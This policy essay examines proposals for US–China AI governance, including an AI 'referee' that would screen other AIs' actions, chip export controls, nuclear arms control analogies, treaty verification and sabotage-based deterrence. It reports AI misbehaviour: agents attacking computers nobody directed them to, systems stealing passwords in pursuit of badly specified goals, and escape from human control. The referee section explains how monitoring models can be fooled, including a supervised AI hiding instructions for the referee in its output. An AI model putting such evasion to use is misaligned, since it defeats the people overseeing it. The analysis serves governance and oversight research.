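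In their 2024 book *Genesis*, Mundie, Kissinger and Schmidt doubt that an AI system could have a morality of its own. In a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), they argue that AIs are not born, do not die, feel no fear, and lack the individuality that would make conceptions of good and evil "theirs". They suggest treating AIs philosophically as literary characters. This view is compatible with the adjudicator, because a filter could sort permitted actions from forbidden ones without a conscience. But it is hard to reconcile with Friedman's comparison to a child, who parents hope will come to care about the rules.

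*Genesis*, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, warns that AI whose conclusions people can't understand could bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". A referee that blocks actions at machine speed, based on principles that can't be put into words, would be such an authority unless it also had to give reasons that people could check.

### Who would check the referee?

Somebody would have to certify that the referee worked, and Friedman doesn't say who. The obvious candidates are the companies that build AI systems, but they have an interest in approving their own products. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company's internal controls are necessary but can't by themselves show outsiders that a system is trustworthy. It proposes independent certification based on outcomes. Outside testers might, for example, send the referee thousands of dangerous and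 harmless requests and publish how many of each it misjudged.

If AI referees checked a billion actions a day and wrongly blocked one in 10,000, they would stop 100,000 legitimate actions every day. Companies would quickly ask for a looser setting, which would let more dangerous actions through.

A harder problem is that the system under supervision might be cleverer than the referee. In *AI Will Transform the World*, an episode of Lynn Thoman's podcast, Mundie said developers could build special AIs tuned to protect human civilisation. A system stronger than such an AI may be able to fool it. But if the referee is as strong as the system it checks, its makers have to find a way to control the referee, which is the same problem it was supposed to solve for other AIs. Mundie acknowledged to Marketplace that using an AI to govern AIs "leads you to a whole other set of questions".

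The problem may be solvable, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. Researchers on AI oversight have studied setups in which a weaker but more trusted model screens a stronger model's actions and passes suspicious ones to people. This works best when the danger is visible in the action itself, and less well when a harmful plan looks like good engineering or when the two models are so similar that they share blind spots.

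An AI system may not need to be more intelligent than the referee to deceive it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI and trust* that in AI "the data and control are on the same path". Ordinary software can usually keep its instructions separate from the material it processes, but a language model takes in both as text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. If the referee is a language model, an AI system could hide instructions for the referee in the output that the referee is judging.

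*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests that a human commission could reopen old decisions once it had help from more capable AI, so a system whose misconduct went undetected today would risk exposure later. This partial defence might discourage a system that cared about later penalties, but it would be no use against irreversible actions, which Friedman fears most.

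The referee depends on researchers finding ways to oversee AI when people can't directly judge whether its work is correct or safe. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* still lists this as a goal in the research agenda it sets out for Schmidt Sciences, a funder that Mundie's co-author Eric Schmidt helped found.

### Keeping the referee in place

Anyone who downloads an openly released model can run it without the wrapper. They can usually retrain it too, which could remove a referee built into the model. At Oxford, Mundie accepted that open-source models had a place in his plan but said they would need policing through technical controls, according to Lang. Lang doesn't report what those controls would be.

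Signatures are one answer, since banks and power companies could turn away unsigned agents whatever model they ran on. Lazar, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, similarly call for systems outside the agents to shape how they deal with institutions. But checking signatures wouldn't stop a hacker who bypasses the check to break into a power company, or someone who only needs a model's advice on making a poison.

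Mundie's own argument against banning AI also counts against the referee. Marketplace's interviewer pointed out that *Genesis* prefers a world without AGI to one with even a single AGI that isn't aligned with humans, and asked why he didn't want to shut the technology down. He replied that a shutdown was a lost cause unless every actor on the planet complied. By that standard, the referee is a lost cause too. He could fairly answer that partial compliance with the referee would still slow the spread of uncontrolled AI, but the same might be true of a shutdown.

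Either government might refuse to install a referee that the other had helped to write. Friedman refuses a Chinese artificial hip because of what its software might do. The referee would be more intrusive, since it would monitor everything that went into and came out of every AI system and could stop any system. An American official who worries about TikTok would hardly welcome Chinese code in the referee, and a Chinese official would have the same worry about American code.

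Publishing the code would help, but a trained model is largely numbers that inspectors can't read like ordinary software, and it can contain hidden behaviour. Each country could instead build its own referee to a common standard, but each would then have to trust that the other's referee met it, which raises the same verification problem as arms treaties.

A narrower scheme looks more practical. In *Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026), the computer scientist Sandy Pentland writes that he has joined academics from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT who are working out the details of what he describes as a US–China agreement on trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. He sees a reasonably clear technical path because merchants and bankers have centuries of shared practice to draw on. He says that aligning AI with different cultures is harder and is moving more slowly. Mundie's referee would need to do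 both, and the essay from Chicago does not resolve how it would handle cultural differences.

### The complaint about one adviser

flyingpenguin's attack on Friedman was a response to one of his columns about Claude Mythos, but it applies more forcefully to the referee. The blogger argues that a student who can't evaluate a subject can't evaluate his tutor either, and can judge only the tutor's confidence. In the 2025 column, Mundie is the only witness to the experiment that supports his own remedy.

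Friedman could have asked better questions, but his column mentions neither of two objections raised at an event seven months earlier. One was Summerfield's objection about values. The other came from the philosopher Philipp Koralus, who argued that collective intelligence needs many independent minds, and that people might do better with personal AI advisers than with a single wise machine. By Lang's account, Mundie conceded that one "philosopher king" AI was unlikely to emerge without rivals. But putting the same referee in every system would bring back some of the danger that worried Koralus, because a mistake in it could spread to all of them.

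Friedman describes Mundie as a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Worth's *AI as the New Polymath*, an undated profile, adds that Mundie continued to advise the company after retiring and helped bring about its agreement with OpenAI. Readers should have known about these ties when judging a proposal to regulate both companies, though the ties don't show that Mundie designed the plan to suit either one.

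Friedman introduces the plan with the words "It may be impossible." Mundie also admits to Thoman that "we don't currently have a solution for the trust question". In February 2025, he had told Marketplace that he and others had built prototypes, but he did not describe them. According to Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026), the framework had become part of a Stanford research initiative by January 2026. In the September 2026 column, as DT Next printed it, Friedman still wanted the two countries to agree on "internal AI guardrails", but he no longer mentioned the adjudicator.

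## Can Washington and Beijing make a deal without trusting each other?

Several writers think the United States and China could agree on AI safety without trusting each other, because each government has its own reasons to fear what AI might do. Friedman wants the two countries to build trust, but these writers would settle for an *interest-based deal*, which rests on shared danger, bargaining power or checks. They disagree most about US export controls on chips. Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading the controls for an agreement, while Mark Beall would tighten them to pressure China into negotiating.

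### The writers and their terms

Mallaby is a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. In spring 2026 he argued in a guest article for The New York Times that the chip controls had failed. In May he explained his position to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. He had just written a book about Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind.

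Beall is president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy. He set out his plan as an outside contributor to Townhall in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published on 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing.

Frederick Kempe writes a weekly column for the Atlantic Council, the think tank he runs. He made his appeal there in *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), ten days before Xi's visit to the White House. Robert Wright publishes his own newsletter, NonZero. His July 2026 article, *The coming US-China rapprochement*, also promotes his new book on AI.

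Miles Brundage and Grace Werner (2025) made an earlier case in *America First Meets Safety First*, which they wrote as outside contributors to a newsletter about AI. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024.

| Writer | Why a deal is possible | What each side would give | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | Neither government wants terrorists to have powerful AI | The US might loosen chip controls; China would stop its companies releasing powerful models for anyone to download | Both governments review models before release, and other countries follow |
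| Beall | Both face AI weapons and runaway AI, and US pressure has China's attention | Both would coordinate on those two risks; the US would give up nothing on chips | One sentence in a joint statement, and an official on each side with the power to follow it up |
| Kempe | Winning the race protects nobody from AI that its makers can't control | Both would put the danger at the top of the summit agenda | Common safeguards between countries that remain rivals |
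| Wright | AI threats cross borders, so national policy can't contain them | Both would accept closer economic, cultural and scientific ties | Talks that last and widen in scope |
| Brundage and Werner | China will get powerful AI anyway, and Trump likes deals | The US would reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilise the government; both would accept checks | Commitments that each side can verify |

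### What the two governments both fear

Mallaby once supported the chip controls, and argued for them in a long Washington Post essay in January 2023. Friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect that people in China wouldn't care about AI safety. On an eight-day book tour there in 2026, he found that they raised the subject before he did. His Chinese publisher organised the trip and he had only about 30 conversations about AI, so the sample is limited. His own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except accelerating AI development. The trip is decent evidence that some people in China are willing to discuss AI safety, but it does little to show that the party would sign an agreement.

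Mallaby's argument for a deal depends more on models with *open weights*, which anyone can download, alter and run. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, an episode of his podcast, he described a large cyberattack in Mexico whose perpetrators had used Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off, but nobody could have cut off attackers running a downloaded model on their own machines. The best downloadable models come from China, so an American ban on open weights would do little unless China joined it. If China did, Mallaby thinks everyone else would have to comply, since no other country can supply its own chips, data centres and leading models.

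He also admits that the two governments' interests might not match. China could restrict a dangerous hacking model at home but let its companies release it abroad, because trouble on the Western internet might suit Beijing. A deal would have to rule that out explicitly. Cheating would at least be easy to spot, because anyone could download the model. That makes open weights a better subject for an agreement between governments that distrust each other than, say, work inside a military laboratory.

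Kempe worries more about loss of control. According to Gândul's *SUA și China în cursa IA*, a Romanian news report that paraphrases his column at length, he argues that the race could keep both countries from seeing this danger. He dislikes the term "rogue AI" because it suggests a machine that suddenly becomes conscious and evil. He says the immediate danger comes from systems that pursue badly specified goals too hard and steal passwords or break into networks to achieve them. This correction is useful to diplomats, who can agree to protect networks without first agreeing on whether a machine has a will of its own.

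Ten months earlier, in the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Kempe had written that failing to keep American leadership in AI "could have generational consequences". He still regards China as a rival, but by September 2026, after reading Amodei's essay, he thought there was a danger that neither country could escape by winning.

Wright draws on Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst he describes as a China hawk, to explain why governments that already fear these things can't simply protect themselves individually. In 2026 the Trump administration held back two powerful American models for some weeks while it assessed their risks. Harris thinks such caution is sensible but takes time, which China could use to catch up or pull ahead. In his view, the United States can therefore safely be careful only if China is careful too, or if America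 damages China's ability to build AI. As Harris puts it, "you're either going to need an international treaty or sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war.

Harris also claims it is "100 percent guaranteed" that China will find ways around the safeguards on the strongest American models. Nobody can be that sure, but his argument holds even if there is only a reasonable chance that China will. Someone who thinks very badly of the Chinese government can also accept the argument, which is why Wright, who isn't a hawk, finds it encouraging.

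### Should America trade the chip controls or tighten them?

Mallaby told The Wire China that he wouldn't give up the controls unilaterally, and that talks could begin while they were still in force. But if China wanted them loosened as part of a deal, that "would be a trade worth considering". He thought the controls slowed China "a bit" and left it about six months behind. To him, such a short lead mattered less than how quickly each country put AI to work in, for example, its law firms and armed forces. He also agreed with China that the controls were an act of aggression.

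His guest on the podcast was Chris McGuire, a CFR colleague who had worked on the controls at Biden's National Security Council. McGuire replied that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than keeping a large American lead. He argued that China could make up for a six-month lead by putting AI to work faster, but not for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He also doubted that Beijing would negotiate in good faith, because Chinese officials believe Washington used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Beall heard a similar view in Beijing. When he mentioned how long the two superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

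McGuire is open to talks. He thinks no government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build, and that the two countries could cooperate on this while competing fiercely. But he doesn't see why America should have to supply its main adversary with chips in return for cooperation that is already in China's interest.

Beall calls a similar arrangement a "competition floor". Above the floor, America would compete as hard as it can on chips, models and markets, and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI. He says every Chinese adviser, laboratory director and strategist he met complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklists, in that order, and then asked to talk about managing risk. He takes this as a sign that the pressure is working.

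The people Beall met may not be typical. He had travelled with two other American policy specialists to argue that losing control of AI was a serious danger (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Chinese experts who agree to such a meeting are probably more interested in the subject than most officials. Their complaints show that the controls hurt, but not that China would make concessions because of them.

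The bigger problem with Beall's idea of leverage is that pressure usually wins a concession because the other side expects some relief in return, and Beall offers none. He wants the controls to tighten whatever China does. He could reply that shared danger is reason enough for Beijing to agree to one sentence and one official. That may be right, but then the deal would result from the danger rather than the controls. He also says the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved nothing because America had no leverage, but its chip controls had by then been in force for 19 months.

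China has leverage of its own. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that Beijing's export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, "spooked" the Trump administration into relaxing its technology policy. China also may not want the chips Washington would be willing to sell. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the United States has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a good but older chip, and that China has in effect blocked its import to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. To make Mallaby's trade attractive, Washington might have to offer its best chips or the machines that make them.

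Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that neither tariff truces nor access to chips "should be bartered" for promises about AI risk. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another way to contain China, and linking them to trade or chips would make that easier to believe. It would also let a quarrel over trade end the safety talks. Beall wants his safety channel to survive such quarrels too, but that is harder if China joined because of chip controls.

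Thorbecke would count the talks a success if each government could see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing in response. Even this modest aim would require more openness from China. Concordia AI, a research group she cites, found that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results alongside a release in the previous year.

A compromise might be to let Chinese companies rent computing power. America can't take back a chip it has sold, but it can cut off a customer who uses a data centre under American control. McGuire says this was once a respectable argument for letting Chinese companies use American clouds, though he thinks AI is now too capable for that. A concession that can be withdrawn would suit governments that don't trust each other, and it would ease part of his worry that China might take the technology and then break the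 deal.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have slowed Chinese AI but haven't stopped it, and their effect seems to have grown since Mallaby made his argument. When he spoke in the spring, a Chinese company could legally train a model on rented American computers, so the six-month gap he took as evidence of failure was the result of controls with a very large loophole. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If that's roughly right, more than two-fifths of China's supply was getting around the controls.

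The Commerce Department closed much of this loophole in November 2026. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will consider each request separately.

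Several Chinese companies have since reported or predicted delays. The best evidence comes from executives speaking on the record, who have little reason to alarm their investors. The president of Tencent told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and update them later, and the chief executive of Alibaba said its shortage of computing power might get worse over the next two years. Other reports rely on unnamed sources, one of whom told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model, until 2027. Zhipu had planned to release it in November, so a rule that took effect that month is very unlikely to be the only reason it was late.

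American companies were also making it harder for Chinese developers to distil their models, which makes the effect of the chip rules harder to estimate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the measures against distillation would affect minor updates first, while the limits on remote computing would have a major effect on the long training runs behind flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the two together could widen the gap from between three and six months to as many as nine. Nobody can test that forecast until the next flagship models appear.

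In the long run, the main question is whether China can make enough good chips itself. McGuire estimated in the spring that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce at most 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's, and Huawei's own plans implied a 17-fold gap in two years. But DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, it will suggest China can train leading models without Nvidia. Analysts told AFP in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the new rules may speed up the move to Chinese chips and make it harder to reverse.

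Mallaby was right that the controls wouldn't keep powerful AI out of China, but "a bit" now looks like an underestimate of what they can do when Washington enforces them. America would therefore give up more in his trade, and China would have more reason to accept it. If Washington means to bargain, it also has a reason not to wait too long, because lifting the controls will matter less to China once Huawei's chips are good enough. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the same choice between trading the controls and enforcing them, but calls a path between the two more likely.

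### Checks and reassurance

Brundage and Werner had argued in 2025 that the controls slowed China's progress but were "only postponing the inevitable". They proposed a political concession rather than trading away the controls. America would reassure Beijing that it didn't intend to use AI to destabilise the Chinese government, for instance by stirring up dissent. Without that assurance, they feared, Chinese leaders might cut corners on safety or even bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

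A promise like this is easy to make, so Beijing may not believe it. Brundage and Werner also want each country to be able to verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking how it uses computing power. The idea is sensible because training the largest models takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But the inspectors would need a reliable count of China's chips, and about a fifth of its computing power comes from smuggled ones. A Chinese company that declared them would be giving Washington evidence of smuggling. The two governments might need to agree on an amnesty first, but that would weaken the export controls.

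Wright doubts that these checks would be enough. He thinks the two countries can begin with a narrow agreement as adversaries, but that AI will eventually require much closer coordination. To support it, he wants "organic transparency", his term for what countries learn about each other when their scientists, companies and citizens deal with one another all the time. Kempe is similarly uneasy and warns against meeting this moment with "transactional instincts", which Brundage and Werner hoped would help Trump make a deal. Wright's proposal would take years, though, and Washington has already restricted these contacts for fear of spying and theft.

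Beall's request was small enough to meet at a single summit, but by late September the two governments had perhaps met half of it. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, writes that their new AI hotline may be no more than an arrangement for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier to answer each other's calls in a crisis.

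## How far does the comparison with nuclear arms control hold?

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can make useful agreements without trusting each other, but those agreements covered weapons that governments owned and could count. Private companies build most advanced AI, and anyone who gets hold of a model can copy it. Hotlines, incident notices and limits on particular uses should carry over to AI fairly easily. A limit on how powerful AI may become would need new ways to check compliance, and researchers have worked out only some of them.

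### What the Cold War agreements did

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. In Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which Foreign Affairs published a few weeks before Kissinger died, they recall that arms control started with a failure. In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations authority should own all atomic weapons and that every country should give up building its own. The Soviet Union refused, and had its own bomb three years later. The arms race that followed gave the two countries more than 60,000 nuclear weapons at its height. While it was going on, though, they agreed on a good many smaller things:

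- Test bans: a treaty of 1963 ended nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, partly to protect people from fallout. Testing carried on underground.
- Hotlines and notices: also in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.
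- Non-proliferation: under the treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear sites.
- Limits and cuts: the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on missile launchers from 1972. Later treaties eliminated intermediate-range missiles (1987) and reduced the long-range ones (1991 and 2010).
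- Inspections: the 1987 treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases.

The United States and the Soviet Union could check the 1972 limits on missiles without taking each other's word. Each counted the other's missile silos with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year, each side agreed to limit its defences and so stay exposed to the other's missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack first.

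Rivals can sign arms control agreements without trusting each other, but enough hostility can still undo them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish foreign-policy institute FIIA, blames the recent loss of several agreements on a wider breakdown in relations. The United States left the 1987 INF Treaty in 2019, and Russia suspended its participation in the 2010 New START treaty in 2023.

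### From Kissinger to Ferguson

Kissinger had earlier been more pessimistic about AI. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quotes him telling an audience that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". A country that benefits from this secrecy has little reason to let others inspect its laboratories.

By 2023 Kissinger and Allison saw a narrow opportunity. Only the United States and China could train the most advanced models, and they thought both would want to keep dangerous ones from spreading, as Washington and Moscow had with nuclear weapons. They asked Presidents Biden and Xi to meet privately. Each leader would say what he feared from AI, what his country was doing about catastrophic risks, and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. A joint group of scientists would prepare the next round of talks,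 and in the long run the two countries would help create an international agency like the IAEA.

Kissinger and Allison's plan was deliberately modest. They thought that calls to pause or abolish AI repeated the mistake of 1946, because no great power had ever given up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They overstated this a little, since the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, in the middle of the Cold War, although it did have nuclear weapons to fall back on.

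The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises a harder problem for the comparison. The nuclear superpowers cooperated to keep the bomb from other countries. With AI, Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous models while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) still recommended nuclear history as the most recent comparable case, but admitted that nobody had confident answers about AI's risks.

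The historian Niall Ferguson revived the argument in June 2026, in The Free Press and in a longer paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the bomb. Ferguson argues that Claude Mythos gave the United States a lead of at least six months in cyberattack, so China has reason to fear that America will strike first. China might respond by moving to control Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. The Soviets put off negotiating until they had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China needs a deal now because it is behind. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance to create a non-proliferation regime for "Mythos-level models".

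Ferguson's own analogy gives a reason to doubt that China would agree to a deal. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States offered a sweeping deal on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, turned it down because it preferred to build its own bomb. China could likewise prefer to catch up in AI. Ferguson's evidence that Beijing is frightened includes an article by its head of state security calling for more work on risks from frontier technologies. That suggests some concern, but hardly a wish to sign an agreement.

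There is also very little time to set up such a regime. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open models, foreign programmes and uncontrolled actors would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so the regime would have needed to be working by some point between October 2026 and October 2027. The first limits on nuclear launchers came 27 years after Hiroshima. If AI treaties followed the same timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT, the equivalent limits would arrive in 2049.

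### How alike are the two technologies?

Kissinger and Allison themselves say that AI differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it, whether anyone can count it, and how fast it changes. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear weapon is inert until somebody launches it, while an advanced AI system may find ways to escape human control.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
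|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Governments | Mostly private companies that compete with one another |
| Can anyone count it? | Yes: warheads and missiles are objects | Chips, yes; models and research ideas, no |
| Is its use visible? | A launch or a large test is hard to miss | A large data centre is visible, but what it is computing isn't |
| How fast does it change? | Slowly enough for talks that take years | A new model can overtake the old one within months |
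| Can anyone copy it? | Each bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium | Once a model's weights are out, copies cost almost nothing |
| Can it act by itself? | No | To some extent: agents have attacked computers nobody told them to attack |

The difference in ownership would make an AI agreement harder to reach and to keep. A Soviet negotiator spoke for the whole Soviet arsenal, but an American president would have to bind several companies by law before promising Beijing anything about them. Those companies might still break the agreement unintentionally, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests, and China would then have to decide whether the violation was an attack or an accident.

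If agents from an American test got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to hear quickly that nobody had sent them. That is a good argument for copying the US–Soviet hotline and the 1971 promise to report accidents. Such an arrangement needs no inspectors or counting, but it works only if the company running the agents notices what they are doing, and it may not.

The comparison also holds for limits on particular uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, judges a ban on all military AI probably infeasible because the technology is too widely available and has many civilian uses. A government can still rule out one use, as Biden and Xi did when they agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

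Non-proliferation carries over to AI only until someone releases the model, because a released model can't be locked up the way uranium can. Friedman's phrase "nuclear bazooka" suggests the worry about a weapon that one person could carry. Limits on the technology itself are the hardest part of nuclear arms control to copy, because they depend on counting what is limited.

### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

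Kissinger and Allison were right that nobody can count ideas, but AI also depends on chips, which can be counted. Like Brundage and Werner, researchers on verification have therefore looked to computing power. They have tried to find ways to check limits on AI by counting chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union checked the missile limits they agreed in 1972 by counting silos.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because a search for secret data centres seems likely to miss some. But inspectors who know where a chip is still don't know what it is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would forbid large-scale training but let existing services such as ChatGPT keep running on the same sort of hardware. One way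 to prevent such training while allowing these services is to restrict how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange enormous amounts of data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could also monitor a site from outside by measuring its electricity use, heat and network traffic. The draft notes that the IAEA already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

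Any monitoring device would meet the same suspicion as Mundie's referee, because neither country would trust a processor made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that passes into and out of a cluster of chips without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could later use the record to help check whether the owner had described the work honestly. But the method covers only clusters that the owner has declared, which is a big limitation given how many chips are smuggled into China.

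*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) addresses detection and acknowledges that much remains unknown. It relies on a single analysis for the claim that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It says researchers haven't studied deliberate concealment enough. It also doesn't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what a government should do after detecting a violation.

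Even if the figure is right, it may be too high to catch every training run that matters. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, about a fifth as many. Frontier training runs have since grown much larger, which makes them easier to find. But better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, so a threshold that made sense in one year could be useless a few years later.

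*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and looks for ways to verify limits on research itself, though it acknowledges that such work could serve as a guide for evaders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the more basic concern that very capable AI might help a cheater defeat the checks.

Verification isn't ready to support a ban on dangerous development, but it may be good enough for a first agreement about the largest data centres. The nuclear powers also began with agreements that satellites could check, and didn't agree to inspections until 15 years later, in 1987. Better checks might also change American politics, because inspectors could help to show whether China was keeping to a pause. The *Fingerprinting* paper quotes Vice President Vance, who said he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development because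 China might not pause.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from threats rather than talks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states deter one another from seizing an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The name plays on *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

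Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning again in reply to critics. It goes roughly like this:

1. A country hands AI research over to a huge fleet of AI systems, which design their own successors. This "intelligence recursion" could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.
2. Its rival can't rely on promises that the winner will behave well. It also fears that the winner will lose control of what it builds.
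3. The rival has the means to interfere. Leading AI projects need enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.
4. It therefore threatens sabotage, beginning with covert interference and climbing through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. At the top of this ladder it attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.
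5. The first country sees the threat and holds back, or lets inspectors in to show that it isn't attempting a recursion.

For deterrence to stay stable, neither country should harden its AI projects so much that the other can't disrupt them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was based on the same logic, limiting missile defences so that both sides' cities stayed vulnerable.

The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI research can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei described in 2026 sounds much like this, since outsiders could not easily have named the day a line was crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly objects that MAIM requires rivals to see each other's progress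 more reliably than they can.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But the state may need those inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, and a threat tied to a line it can't monitor isn't very convincing.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delays. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model and move work to another site. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's analyst had seen, in which people play out a crisis, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly and both kept going. The analyst admits that a few games don't prove much. But if sabotage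 can only cause delays, a government that fears domination will be tempted to threaten something worse.

The highest levels of escalation are frightening for the attacker too. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide to risk American superintelligence rather than attack and risk nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

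Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced. Under MAIM a state strikes before its rival succeeds, so it needn't be able to retaliate after an attack, and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who did it. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague thresholds, since America has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid.

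MAIM's proponents are most convincing when they argue that the danger comes from the race and not from their name for it. A government that believed its rival was about to dominate the world might well consider sabotage, whether or not it had read about MAIM. But their own example of a pre-emptive campaign is American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and China does, so success against the weaker country is poor evidence of how two nuclear powers would behave.

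MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor. This makes deterrence more practical, but it would delay useful AI along with the dangerous kind and require much the same monitoring as a treaty.

### The case that China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all such treaties. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

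They say that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also think China wants a treaty because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Ferguson agrees that China is behind, but concludes that now is the time to negotiate.

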